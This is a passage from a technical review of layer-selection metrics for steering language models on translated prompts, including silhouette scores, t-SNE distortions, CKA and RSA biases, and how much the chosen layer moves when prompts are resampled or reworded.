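Languages could easily produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 100 questions, and within each language their hidden states at some layer are all at distance 1 from each other. Each question has the same hidden state in Spanish as in Portuguese, and the same hidden state in Hindi as in Urdu. The two pairs of languages differ only by a shift of length D, the same for every question and at right angles to the differences between questions.

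| Distance D between the pairs | Query silhouette | Language silhouette | Language silhouette with b(i) averaged over all other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.45 |

The ordinary language silhouette is the same whether the pairs coincide or lie twice as far apart as the questions. The query silhouette falls, so the LASA rule would still select the layer with D = 0, but the language term contributes nothing to that choice. This problem can arise with any prompt set that includes closely related languages.

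### The real cell data

Rautenstrauch and Ohler then compared versions of three real data sets with increasing amounts of batch correction.

| Data | Cells | Batch silhouette | Cell-type silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow, four samples from two sites | 24,704 | Wrong order, favouring some worse versions | Almost equal for no correction and weak correction |
| Lung atlas | 584,944 | Right order, but small differences | About equal for weak and full correction |
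| Breast atlas | 51,367 | Reversed order | Right order |

The full bone marrow set of 69,249 cells gave the same results as the four samples. The right order is less certain here than in a simulation, because it assumes that the stronger corrections really were better. Rautenstrauch and Ohler produced the better versions of the bone marrow data with their own integration software. They also simulated gene data with five levels of batch effect, where they controlled the answer.

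Their simplest remedy keeps the silhouette but computes b(i) over all other batches instead of the nearest one, as in the last column of the language table. They call this BRAS and use cosine distance, which better distinguished good integrations from bad ones. Another option, CiLISI, measures how well batches mix among each cell's neighbours, separately for each cell type. BRAS and CiLISI both ranked all the real and simulated gene data correctly.

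For cell types, they recommend running a clustering algorithm on the vectors and comparing its clusters with the known types. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well the two agree, and is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Any measure of mixing has to be paired with a measure like this, because software can mix batches perfectly by erasing the differences between cell types. This happened in one of the simulations, and the ARI detected it.

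These remedies need adapting for translated prompts. BRAS works within one cell type at a time, which here would mean one question at a time. A question usually has only one prompt per language, so each language would be a group of one, with a silhouette of 0 by convention. Researchers would have to add several paraphrases of each question in each language. The LASA rule instead pools all questions in a language into one group. Rautenstrauch and Ohler generally advise against the equivalent batch score, because a group that mixes many cell types has an irregular shape, which makes the score erratic.

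### Group sizes, weak separation and shape

Teng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?*, studied a different task, choosing the number of groups. They simulated networks of 240 or 600 nodes with three or eight true groups. Nodes in the same group were more likely to be linked. They used an algorithm to divide each network into 2 to 20 groups and chose the division with the best silhouette score. The distance between two nodes was one minus the strength of their link. They ran each setting 200 times.

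Group size mattered a great deal. These are the results for 600 nodes in three groups, with links between 60 per cent of pairs within a group:

| Linked pairs between groups | Correct number, equal groups | Correct number, groups of 80, 10 and 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 100% | 2% |
| 35% | 100% | 77% |
| 40% | 100% | 47% |

With unequal groups, the silhouette typically rose when the algorithm merged the two small ones. In every unequal setting where the silhouette gave the right number of groups more than half the time, including the one at 77 per cent, the groups were largely wrong, with a median ARI between 0.25 and 0.4. With eight groups, one of them holding 65 per cent of the nodes, the silhouette gave the right number in at most 1 per cent of runs.

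Weak separation caused errors even when the groups were equal. With 240 nodes in three groups and 40 per cent of pairs linked within groups, the success rate was 100 per cent when 15 per cent of pairs between groups were linked, 89 per cent when 20 per cent were, and 11 per cent when 25 per cent were. One weakly separated pair of groups was enough to cause failure. In another setting with 240 nodes, the success rate fell from 96 per cent to 0 when links between just two of the groups rose from 30 to 40 per cent.

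For non-convex shapes, Teng and colleagues give only one example, three concentric rings with 200 points each. The silhouette score was higher for 15 groups than for the true three. Points on opposite sides of a ring are far apart, so cutting the rings into smaller pieces reduces a(i).

The silhouette did better in some of their other simulations, which also resemble hidden states more closely. In networks where every pair of nodes has a link and only the strengths differ, it recovered the right groups every time, regardless of their sizes, as long as every link within a group was stronger than every link between groups. Unequal sizes caused problems when the two ranges of link strengths overlapped.

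Groups that sit close together, like the weakly separated pair, can also mislead someone choosing a layer, even when the groups are already fixed and can't be miscounted. If a layer places all the cooking questions near one another and all the chemistry questions near one another, b(i) is small for every prompt. That layer can have a lower query silhouette than one that spreads questions evenly, although grouping by topic is also organisation by meaning.

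### Averaging over points or over clusters

In symbols, the two averages that Pavlopoulos and colleagues compared, over all N points and over the K clusters C(k), are

S(points) = (1/N) Σ s(i)

S(clusters) = (1/K) Σ over k of [mean of s(i) in C(k)]

Enlarging an isolated cluster had raised the average over points, but enlarging a cluster close to others lowered it. The average over clusters again stayed stable. On real data, the choice of average can change the conclusion. For a very unbalanced dataset of forest types, the average over points was 0.08 and the average over clusters was 0.25. For a dataset of glass samples, the average over points was the higher of the two, at 0.31 compared with 0.20.

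Averaging the silhouette over clusters doesn't fix its other weaknesses. The cluster average was highest at the true number of classes in only two of eight real data sets, and the average over points in one. The cluster average also loses its advantage if researchers compute it on a random subsample, which may contain few or no points from a small cluster, so Pavlopoulos and colleagues draw equal numbers of points from each cluster.

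For hidden states, the choice between the averages matters when translations are missing and also when groups differ in size, such as unequal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

### Comparing scores from different spaces

Wang and Ye used images with known labels to test the other departure from Rousseeuw's use, comparing silhouettes between sets of vectors. They trained a clustering network called JULE with 42 settings on each of eight image collections. Each training run produced its own vectors and clusters. When they scored each set of clusters on the vectors from its own run, the silhouette scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.49 with the clusters' agreement with the true labels. When they scored each set on the vectors from every run and averaged the results, the correlation rose to 0.69.

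The difference was larger when they varied the number of clusters in another network, DEPICT. Silhouette scores from separate spaces had a correlation of −0.14 with the truth, compared with 0.67 for the pooled scores. Pooling can't help someone choose a layer, though, because the spaces are what they want to compare.

### What theory guarantees about t-SNE

Several theorems describe when a t-SNE plot shows clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed the opening phase of the algorithm, called early exaggeration, in which the software multiplies all the neighbour probabilities p(ij) by a constant α, often 12. They assume that points in the same cluster have sufficiently high p(ij), that the map starts from a tiny square, and that α and the step size h are suitable. The standard settings are suitable up to roughly 20,000 points, more than most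 prompt sets contain. Each cluster on the map then shrinks exponentially until

diameter ≤ c · h · [α Σ p(ij) over points j in other clusters + 1/n]

where n is the number of points and c is a constant. If a point has almost no probability of picking neighbours from other clusters, the right-hand side is tiny and its cluster contracts to a small ball.

This does not guarantee that the balls lie in different places, though Linderman and Steinerberger consider it extremely unlikely that two clusters would converge to the same centre from a random start. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) points out that all the clusters could in principle collapse into each other, leaving no readable plot. It provides a guarantee against this for several kinds of well-separated data, including mixtures of Gaussian clouds.

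All these results start from clustered data and derive a clustered plot. A researcher looking at a plot needs the reverse, and Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that the strength of the clustering does not follow from the plot. Their main argument is short. Add a constant C to every squared distance D² between points. Each term in the neighbour probabilities becomes

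exp(−(D² + C)/2σ²) = exp(−C/2σ²) · exp(−D²/2σ²)

The extra factor appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. Rescaling all distances also makes no difference, because the widths σ adjust. Shrinking the distances and adding a constant can therefore bring the silhouette of any clustered data arbitrarily close to 0 without changing the possible t-SNE maps. Even a map with a perfect silhouette of 1 can come from data with a silhouette near 0.

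Bergam and colleagues showed this with data on 2,638 blood cells. They built an "impostor" data set with much weaker separation, whose t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's. The impostor kept the order of all distances, so every cell had the same nearest neighbours. The plot reflected those neighbours correctly but gave no information about the size of the gaps.

This property can also be useful. Noise in extra dimensions shrinks the silhouette, but it has little effect on t-SNE because it raises all squared distances by roughly the same amount. Bergam and colleagues plotted two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, and the maps looked much the same throughout, although the distances became more nearly equal. A plot can therefore show a real separation that barely raises the silhouette. But noise also adds random variation to the distances, and once that variation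 exceeds the gap between the groups, the neighbours become unreliable.

### One point can hide the clusters

When the distances between points are all nearly equal, small changes in them can greatly change a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues prove that every map t-SNE can produce can also come from a data set whose points are arbitrarily close to equidistant. They drew several very different maps of 200 points whose squared distances differed by no more than about 1 per cent.

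Adding a single point can make clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. In one experiment, t-SNE showed two clear clusters for 400 points sampled from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, but the clusters disappeared when one point was added at the overall mean. In nearly equidistant data, the distance from a point to the mean is only about 0.7 times the distance between two points. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most others, in effect an extreme hub, and took up much of their neighbour probability.

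In another experiment, they used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, represented by 1,024-dimensional vectors from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 specially constructed points could halve the articles' silhouette score on the t-SNE map. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not damage the clusters, because t-SNE drew the outliers close to the rest of the data. They prove that no t-SNE map can show a point as an extreme outlier.

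The disruptive points were constructed deliberately, so these results don't show how often ordinary data cause such failures. However, the posts with no text that Nielsen and Hansen found among their hubs are a plausible natural example. Removing empty or boilerplate prompts before plotting is an easy precaution.

### Neighbours on maps of cells

Biologists disagree about how well maps of real data preserve neighbours. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest on maps made by t-SNE and a similar method, UMAP. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, two sets of 30 share about 14 members. They also ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the maps correlated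 at 0.4 or less with those in the full data.

Their test of mixing is the most relevant to plots coloured by language. They merged two collections of pancreas cells with each of two integration methods. Both methods mixed the collections about equally well in the full space, but on the UMAP maps the collections looked mixed with one method and separate with the other. t-SNE produced similar distortions. In another data set, cells from two conditions were completely unmixed in the full space but looked well mixed on the map. When languages blend on a t-SNE plot of an LLM layer, as on the plots in *LASA*, the blending could be the same artefact.

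Chari and Pachter also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, and by their measures it preserved distances about as well as t-SNE or UMAP. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE does not aim to preserve. They instead measured how often neighbours on a map belonged to the same cell type. The figure was more than 90 per cent for t-SNE and UMAP, compared with under 62 per cent for the elephant and for a plot of the first two principal components. Every map preserved fewer than 40 per cent of the exact neighbours in the original data. The cell-type labels came from earlier clustering, which could have favoured t-SNE, but a simulation with known types gave the same result.

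These findings are compatible because a cell's neighbours on the map usually come from the same region of the full space, even though they are mostly not its exact neighbours there. Lause and colleagues also found that cell types had much higher silhouettes on the maps than in the original space. A silhouette computed from t-SNE coordinates would therefore partly measure the algorithm's effect on the data.

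A t-SNE plot can suggest which prompts are near one another if the pattern holds across different starting positions and perplexities, and a check of neighbours in the full space confirms it. The gaps between clusters should not be read as distances, and *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* gives the same warning about plots of cells. Cluster size is also uninformative, because t-SNE evens out differences in density. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists lost density variation and exaggerated differences between clusters as known artefacts of the method. Lause and colleagues still recommend the plots for forming hypotheses, whereas Chari and Pachter consider them counterproductive even for that. Both groups reject using them for quantitative conclusions, so the disagreement hardly matters for choosing a layer.

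### What carries over to language-model layers

The theorems and the nearest-cluster issue depend only on distances between points, so they apply to hidden states as well as cells. They show that a good silhouette score or a clean plot can be misleading, but not how often this happens in language models. The error rates above don't apply to language models, because Teng and colleagues varied the number of groups in networks, and the cell studies involved technical distortions that may be nothing like the differences between languages. Only the news-article test used language-model vectors, and it used one representation of each text and did not compare layers.

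Researchers could get closer to an answer by adding a known effect to real hidden states. They could take a layer where translations lie close together, shift some languages by increasing amounts, and check whether the selection score falls as it should. Shifting related languages together would test for the nearest-cluster issue. Repeating this at several layers would also show whether the same shift lowers the score equally at each one, which a fair comparison of raw scores between layers requires.

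## Tests with known answers: CKA and RSA

CKA and RSA compare two sets of hidden states, so a test with a known answer needs two sets whose relation the experimenter controls. Unrelated sets should score near 0. Two versions of a network that compute the same function should arguably score high, and networks that rely on different features of their inputs should not. CKA and RSA can fail each of these tests, although a standard correction largely fixes the failure on unrelated sets.

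### Similarity between unrelated data

The numerator of CKA sums the products of corresponding entries in two tables of dot products. The diagonal of each table holds the dot product of every hidden state with itself. In high dimensions, these entries are much larger than the others because independent vectors are nearly at right angles. Any two tables with this pattern match well, even if they have nothing else in common.

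Take 100 independent Gaussian vectors of width 4,096, with variance 1 in each dimension. The diagonal entries are about 4,096, while the others scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 64. The diagonal therefore accounts for about 98 per cent of the sum of squares in the table, and the CKA with a second, unrelated set is also about 0.98. In general, for n inputs and widths p₁ and p₂, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the approximation

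CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + n/p₁)(1 + n/p₂))

At a width of 4,096 on both sides, this report's own calculation from the formula gives:

| Inputs | CKA of unrelated Gaussian data |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 |
| 40,960 | 0.09 |

A few hundred translated prompts fall near the top of this table.

The error can differ between layers and change their ranking, even though all layers of a transformer usually have the same width. If the variance differs between directions, the participation ratio (the measure of effective dimension introduced earlier) replaces p in the formula. This is also the report's own calculation, and it holds for Gaussian data. With 200 prompts, unrelated states would score about 0.19 at a layer with a participation ratio of 48 and about 0.83 at a layer with a ratio of 1,000. A curve of CKA across layers can therefore rise just because the hidden states spread over more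 directions.

Experiments support the formula. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, generated two unrelated Gaussian sets, each with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, and measured a CKA of 0.976, as the formula predicts. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, kept one random matrix at 1,024 inputs by 1,024 columns and widened a second from 10 columns to 250,000. CKA depended strongly on the width, and the formula predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range.

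Murphy and colleagues then used CKA to compare two image-recognition networks with recordings of human brain activity for the same pictures, 720 in one experiment and 1,854 in another. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the brain's response to a different one. For brain scans (fMRI), the correct pairing scored only slightly higher than the shuffled one, and for magnetic recordings (MEG) the two scores were equal. CKA also rose from layer to layer in both networks, even with the shuffled recordings, so someone looking for the most brain-like layer would have found a clear trend in data with no real correspondence.

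### Debiasing

The standard remedy is to set the diagonals to zero. Let K and L be the two tables of dot products with zeros on the diagonal, k(i) and l(i) the totals of row i, and k and l the grand totals. The debiased estimator computes

H(K,L) = [Σ K(ij)L(ij) − 2/(n−2) · Σ k(i)l(i) + k·l/((n−1)(n−2))] / (n(n−3))

and then

debiased CKA = H(K,L) / √(H(K,K) · H(L,L))

The first term is the familiar sum of products. The other two subtract the means without bringing the diagonal back in. The result can be slightly negative, and for unrelated data it averages close to 0. In the Gaussian test by Tang and colleagues, the correction reduced the score from 0.976 to 0.001. Murphy and colleagues also got values near 0 for random and shuffled data, and only the debiased version reproduced the known match between early visual areas of the brain and early layers of the network. Kornblith and colleagues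 added the correction to an updated version of their paper in 2019, but Murphy and colleagues note that uncorrected scores have continued to appear in publications.

In real language models the bias can be smaller than in Gaussian data. Tang and colleagues studied a method that uses CKA to detect whether one model was derived from another. They ran 200 questions through 14 models from seven families and compared the hidden states of the last token at layer 18. The average CKA between models from different families was 0.718 before debiasing and 0.646 after. The drop was modest, probably because the hidden states have a low effective dimension.

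A debiased score of 0.65 between models with no common origin is still high. Using all layers of seven models, Tang and colleagues found scores from 0.61 to 0.80 for every pair. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell only from 0.69 to 0.46. All the models had received the same questions, so even random weights probably turn questions that share words into related hidden states. Zero is therefore too low a baseline for a CKA score between languages. Better baselines are the score of an untrained copy of the model and the score after pairing each English question with the wrong Swahili one.

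Chun and colleagues found a second bias, which works in the opposite direction. Neuroscientists record only some of the neurons in a brain region, and debiased CKA then comes out too low. The expected score is the true one multiplied by

1 / √((1 + (γ₁−1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂−1)/Q₂))

where Q is the number of recorded neurons and γ the participation ratio of the full population. If both populations have a participation ratio of 300 and the researchers record 200 neurons from each, a perfect match scores only about 0.40. Chun and colleagues confirmed the effect by comparing two separate sets of electrodes in the same region of the same monkey, where the true value should be 1. They also object to how Murphy and colleagues interpret the debiased estimator. It gives 0 for random matrices however many neurons are recorded, but this does not make it insensitive to the number of neurons when the true similarity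 is above 0. Their own estimator corrects for the sampling of both inputs and neurons.

Someone choosing a layer in a language model can usually record every dimension, so they rarely need this second correction unless they keep only a random subset of dimensions to save memory. The first correction takes almost no extra work and should be routine, but it doesn't remove the random variation from having few prompts. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) used 10,000 images per comparison to get stable values.

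### A few inputs can determine the score

Debiasing also does not protect CKA from the influence of inputs that lie far from the rest. Davari and colleagues showed this in papers from 2022 and 2023, which Murphy and colleagues summarise. Moving a subset of the points changed CKA, and targeted changes could set it to almost any value without altering what the network did. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), Davari and colleagues could also choose the CKA scores between several layers in advance and modify the network to produce them.

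The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a large set of prompts has identical hidden states in English and Swahili, with a participation ratio of 50, so that CKA is 1. Now shift a random 5 per cent of the Swahili states along a direction that none of the states used before. By this report's own calculation, CKA falls as follows:

| Size of the shift, relative to the typical distance between prompts | CKA |
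|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.16 |

A linear probe that worked before the shift works equally well afterwards, because the original directions are unchanged. If later layers ignore the new direction, the model's output doesn't change either. The new direction affects CKA so much because CKA weights directions by their variance, and even a few distant points add a lot of variance.

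Davari and colleagues made such changes on purpose, but similar distortions can arise in ordinary training. Researchers comparing all pairs of layers in large image networks had found blocks of consecutive layers that were nearly identical by CKA. Nguyen and Raghu (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the blocks to a small group of dominant images with a simple visual property in common. These images produced a very large first principal component that the layers in a block shared. Retraining the same network from a different random start could change both the dominant images and their common property.

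The blocks of similar layers in the image networks reflected a real but simple property of a few images, and they revealed little about how the layers handled the rest. A block in the middle of a language model could easily be mistaken for a stage that processes meaning. A researcher should first remove the prompts whose hidden states have the largest norms after the mean is subtracted, and check whether the block remains.

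### Do the scores track what networks do?

In 2021, Ding and colleagues used BERT, a language model, and ResNet, an image model, to test whether networks that behave differently also get lower similarity scores. According to the 2023 survey, orthogonal Procrustes distance generally tracked the differences in behaviour better than CKA did. Procrustes rotates one set of hidden states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. In another study in the survey, researchers deleted neurons from image networks. Both CKA and Procrustes tracked the damage better than measures based on canonical correlation, which ignore differences in variance between directions. No measure was best across all the tests.

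These studies are now mainly of historical interest, and newer tests have not identified a clearly best measure either. One approach, model stitching, joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer and measures how well the combination performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with stitching on two image collections and concludes that CKA values are harder to interpret. The two measures could differ considerably on inputs constructed to produce the same internal states in the first network as ordinary images do.

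*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) applied standard similarity measures, including CKA and RSA, to pairs of image networks known to be equivalent. Armenta made each pair by multiplying neurons' activations by constants and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate, which changes the hidden states but not the network's function. None of the eight measures that returned a value recovered the exact equivalence. Two forms of canonical correlation would have, but only because they are unaffected by any invertible linear change, the property that led Kornblith and colleagues to reject them.

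These measures can also miss real differences between networks. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a training objective that changed how the neurons were organised. RSA, CKA and a Procrustes score stayed statistically the same, but the altered networks relied on different parts of the images and differed in how well they handled unfamiliar data.

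A very small network can show why CKA scores some equivalent codes as different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that respond to angles on a circle, each to the half of the circle around its preferred angle. A linear readout can recover the angle perfectly both before and after all four preferred angles rotate together. But the dot products between the neurons' responses to neighbouring test angles range from 0 to 0.5 depending on the rotation. For the four test angles in the example, the CKA between the two extreme versions is about 0.82 by this report's calculation, although both carry the same information. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth do not consider this sensitivity a defect in itself. Whether it is useful depends on the scientific question, and the two codes are equivalent only for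 tasks that treat all angles alike.

CKA can therefore change from one layer to the next without any change in the information later layers can extract, and it can stay constant even when how the network works has changed.

### Confounded inputs in RSA

An RSA score also doesn't show which input features produced the two tables of dissimilarities. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one system that registers only an object's shininess and another that registers only its shape. If shiny objects in the test set also tend to have similar shapes, the two systems will produce similar tables.

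The test used an image network called VGG-16 and pictures from ten categories. One copy of the network learned from ordinary pictures. Other copies learned from pictures with a single coloured pixel added, whose position revealed the category. These copies learned to use only the pixel, so they classified perfectly when it was present and performed near chance when it was not. The first copy ignored the pixel.

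For one copy, the researchers chose the ten pixel positions so that categories the ordinary network placed close together also got pixels that were close together. On pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between this copy and the ordinary network was almost as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances or reversed them. All the copies scored low on pictures without the pixel.

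The same method worked with brain data. A network that used only a small patch in each picture matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaques as well as a normally trained network did. A confound may be unlikely to follow another system's distances so closely by accident, so Dujmović and colleagues also tried placing the pixels by category, with animals on one side and objects on the other, faces near faces and bodies near bodies. A network that used these pixels matched human brain recordings as well as a normal network did, while one that used randomly placed pixels did not. Any feature that follows the same hierarchy of categories could have this effect.

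Prompt sets for language models often have such a hierarchy. A set might contain harmful and harmless requests, divided into topics that each have their own style. Features that survive translation, such as length and numerals, could then vary by topic and produce a high RSA score between the English and Swahili versions without any contribution from meaning.

Dujmović and colleagues say they are criticising a common inference from RSA, not RSA itself. Their experiments show that confounds can produce high scores, but don't establish that this happened in any particular published study. They recommend comparing the data with tables built from explicit hypotheses. For translated prompts, a researcher could build one table from differences in length and another from shared names and numerals, then check whether either matches the hidden states as well as a table based on meaning does. This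 works only for confounds the researcher has thought of, so it also helps to write prompts in which length and style vary independently of topic.

### Simple features take up most of the variance

Even with perfect estimates and no confounds, CKA and RSA mostly reflect whatever varies most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether the features that vary most also matter most to a network's output. They trained small networks to compute several independent features of each input, with a separate output for each feature. In the simplest case, the input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one position, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other positions was odd. The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs, and both had the same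 role because each determined one output.

In the hidden states just before the output, however, the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters for the easy feature and no visible trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time but fell to chance on the hard one. A t-SNE plot showed the hard feature somewhat more clearly when there was one easy feature, but once the network had learned enough easy features, the hard one was difficult to find there too.

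These shares of variance translate into very different cluster scores. If a feature divides the inputs into two equal groups and explains a share f of the variance, the two-cloud formula from the theory section becomes

silhouette ≈ 1 − √((1 − f)/(1 + f))

which gives about 0.42 for the easy feature and 0.05 for the hard one. In CKA between two such networks, the hard feature gets only about a hundredth of the easy one's weight. A linear classifier, the network's own output layer, reads both features without error.

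RSA between networks gave equally misleading results. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained only on hard features could look more similar to networks trained on easier tasks than to other networks trained on the same task. Cosine distance gave similar results to Euclidean distance.

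Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other part is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spread its variance over different directions. Features present in 10 per cent of the training data also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of it. In transformers, features that had to appear earlier in the output accounted for more variance.

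In the experiment most relevant to steering, Lampinen and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector for each feature and added multiples of it to the hidden states. They could flip the network's answer about either feature on every input without affecting the other, unless the change to the hidden states was extremely large. The hard feature needed a much smaller change than the easy one. It was at least as easy to steer in this network despite its poor cluster score, so a low score was no reason to look for another layer.

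A feature's high variance can be more informative about how a module attached to the network will behave. Lampinen and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the hidden states to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A module trained on hidden states may similarly favour the features that vary most there, which is a reason to prefer a layer where the relevant feature accounts for much of the variance.

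The bias varies across networks and layers. In transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, the part that reads the input. Just before the output, the type of the first bracket, a much simpler feature, explained the most. In some image networks, shape explained more variance than colour, although the networks learned colour first. In some small networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one by the end of training. A researcher therefore can't correct a score by assuming that simple features are always exaggerated by the same amount.

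Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were small and their data artificial. They cite a study of larger image networks with compatible results, but larger models could have different biases. They also emphasise that the prominent features did affect the output. Analysing hidden states can therefore correctly identify some of the features a network uses, but it is risky to assume that it has found them all. In the 2025 paper, they add that ignoring variance altogether would create a different bias, because most directions in a network's hidden states may be noise. Even causal experiments solve only part of the problem, since researchers usually choose what to test by first looking for strong patterns.

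Language and script may be like the easy feature in these experiments, because a single token often reveals them, whereas the meaning of a question depends on many tokens. If so, language could take up most of the variance at a layer that also represents meaning well enough for later layers to use. That is an extrapolation from small networks, and testing it requires changing the hidden states of a real model.

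### What CKA and RSA can contribute to choosing a layer

CKA and RSA measure similarity to a reference, so a researcher must choose a reference before using either to pick an intervention site. The reference might be another language, another layer, another model or a table built from a hypothesis. For example, a researcher can compare English with Swahili to find the layer where the questions are arranged most similarly in the two languages. The languages can still occupy separate regions there, so a high score doesn't imply that one steering vector will work in both.

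Comparing layers can save some work. If debiased CKA is close to 1 across a run of consecutive layers, and stays there after dominant prompts are removed, it makes sense to try one or two of those layers first and the others only if the results are promising. The layers may still respond differently to steering, because a vector added earlier passes through more of the network. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA descriptively like this, to compare layers within and between networks and to recognise when a network had become too deep.

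Comparing models might also help when a full sweep has already found the best layer in one model and a researcher wants to steer a fine-tuned version of it. The layer with the most similar hidden states is a reasonable first guess. This is less promising for unrelated models, because high similarity is common among them. In the test by Tang and colleagues, a small Qwen model was slightly more similar to a larger model from an earlier generation (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

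Each layer's score also needs to be compared with an upper limit for that layer. When Chun and colleagues compared image networks with monkey brains, the networks matched a late visual area less well than an early one. But two monkeys also matched each other less well in the late area, by a similar factor, so relative to that limit the networks did about equally well in both areas. For translated prompts, the limit could be the score between two sets of English paraphrases. If that score is 0.9 at one layer and 0.6 at another, an English–Swahili score of 0.55 is a much better result at the second layer.

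## Resampling studies: how the choice of prompts moves the result

People usually choose a layer using a single set of a few hundred prompts. If a different set written for the same purpose would have led to another layer, the choice depends on which prompts they happened to use. Researchers can measure this dependence by resampling or rewording the prompts and repeating the analysis.

### One more question

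In the four-point example with Swahili at distance 1, we can add a question C that is nearly a paraphrase of B, at (0,3.5) in English and (1,3.5) in Swahili. For the English version of B, a is still 1, but the nearest other group is now C, at distances 0.5 and 1.12, so b ≈ 0.81 and s ≈ −0.19. All four versions of B and C get this value, while both versions of A stay at 0.68, so the query silhouette drops to 0.10.

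| Questions in the set | Query silhouette | Language silhouette | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.68 | −0.31 | 0.98 |
| A, B and C, with C at height 3.5 | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| A, B and C, with C at height 6 | 0.68 | −0.22 | 0.90 |

The network is the same in all three rows, and so are the hidden states for A and B.

An extra question can also change which layer the LASA rule selects. Suppose a second layer keeps translations at distance 1 but spaces the questions evenly, at heights 0, 2 and 4. With only A and B in the set, its gap is 0.72, so the rule selects the original layer, whose gap is 0.98. Adding C lowers the second layer's gap to 0.68 and the original layer's to 0.18, so the rule selects the second layer instead.

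Adding questions tends to lower the query silhouette even when none are near-paraphrases, because the nearest other question is likely to be closer in a larger set. Suppose a prompt's distances to the other questions are roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of their mean, and its translations lie at 0.6 of that mean. The query silhouette is about 0.30 with 10 questions, 0.20 with 100 and 0.11 with 1,000.

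The language silhouette responds differently because its groups are few and large. A new question adds a group to the query partition but only enlarges the existing groups in the language partition. In the table, moving C out to height 6 restores the query silhouette to 0.68, but the language silhouette is −0.22 instead of −0.31. This is because each prompt's translation is now one of three points in the other language instead of one of two. A new language has the opposite effect, since it adds a candidate for the nearest language and enlarges every question's group. Gaps from prompt sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and no fixed value of the gap can count as good.

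### Rewording the prompts

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested whether an automatic selector still chooses the same layer when the prompts are reworded without changing their meaning. The selector, LayerNavigator, scores each layer by how well and how consistently examples separate along the steering direction. They ran it on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, using six sets of yes/no questions about traits such as conscientiousness. Each set had 800 training questions. They then reworded these questions in three ways, recomputed the steering vectors and ran the selector again.

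With four kinds of steering vector, this gives 120 combinations of model, question set and vector. The median shift in the chosen layer was about four layers, in models that have between 28 and 48. In 27 combinations it was ten or more, and in eight the layer did not move under any rewording. The abstract gives 17 as the largest shift, but the full results include averages of 20 and 21. Most of the large shifts came from one kind of vector:

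| Steering vector | Median shift in layers | Combinations with a shift of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of greatest variance | 12.0 | 16 of 30 |
| Difference in means | 4.3 | 4 of 30 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 4.0 | 5 of 30 |
| Learned non-linear function | 3.3 | 2 of 30 |

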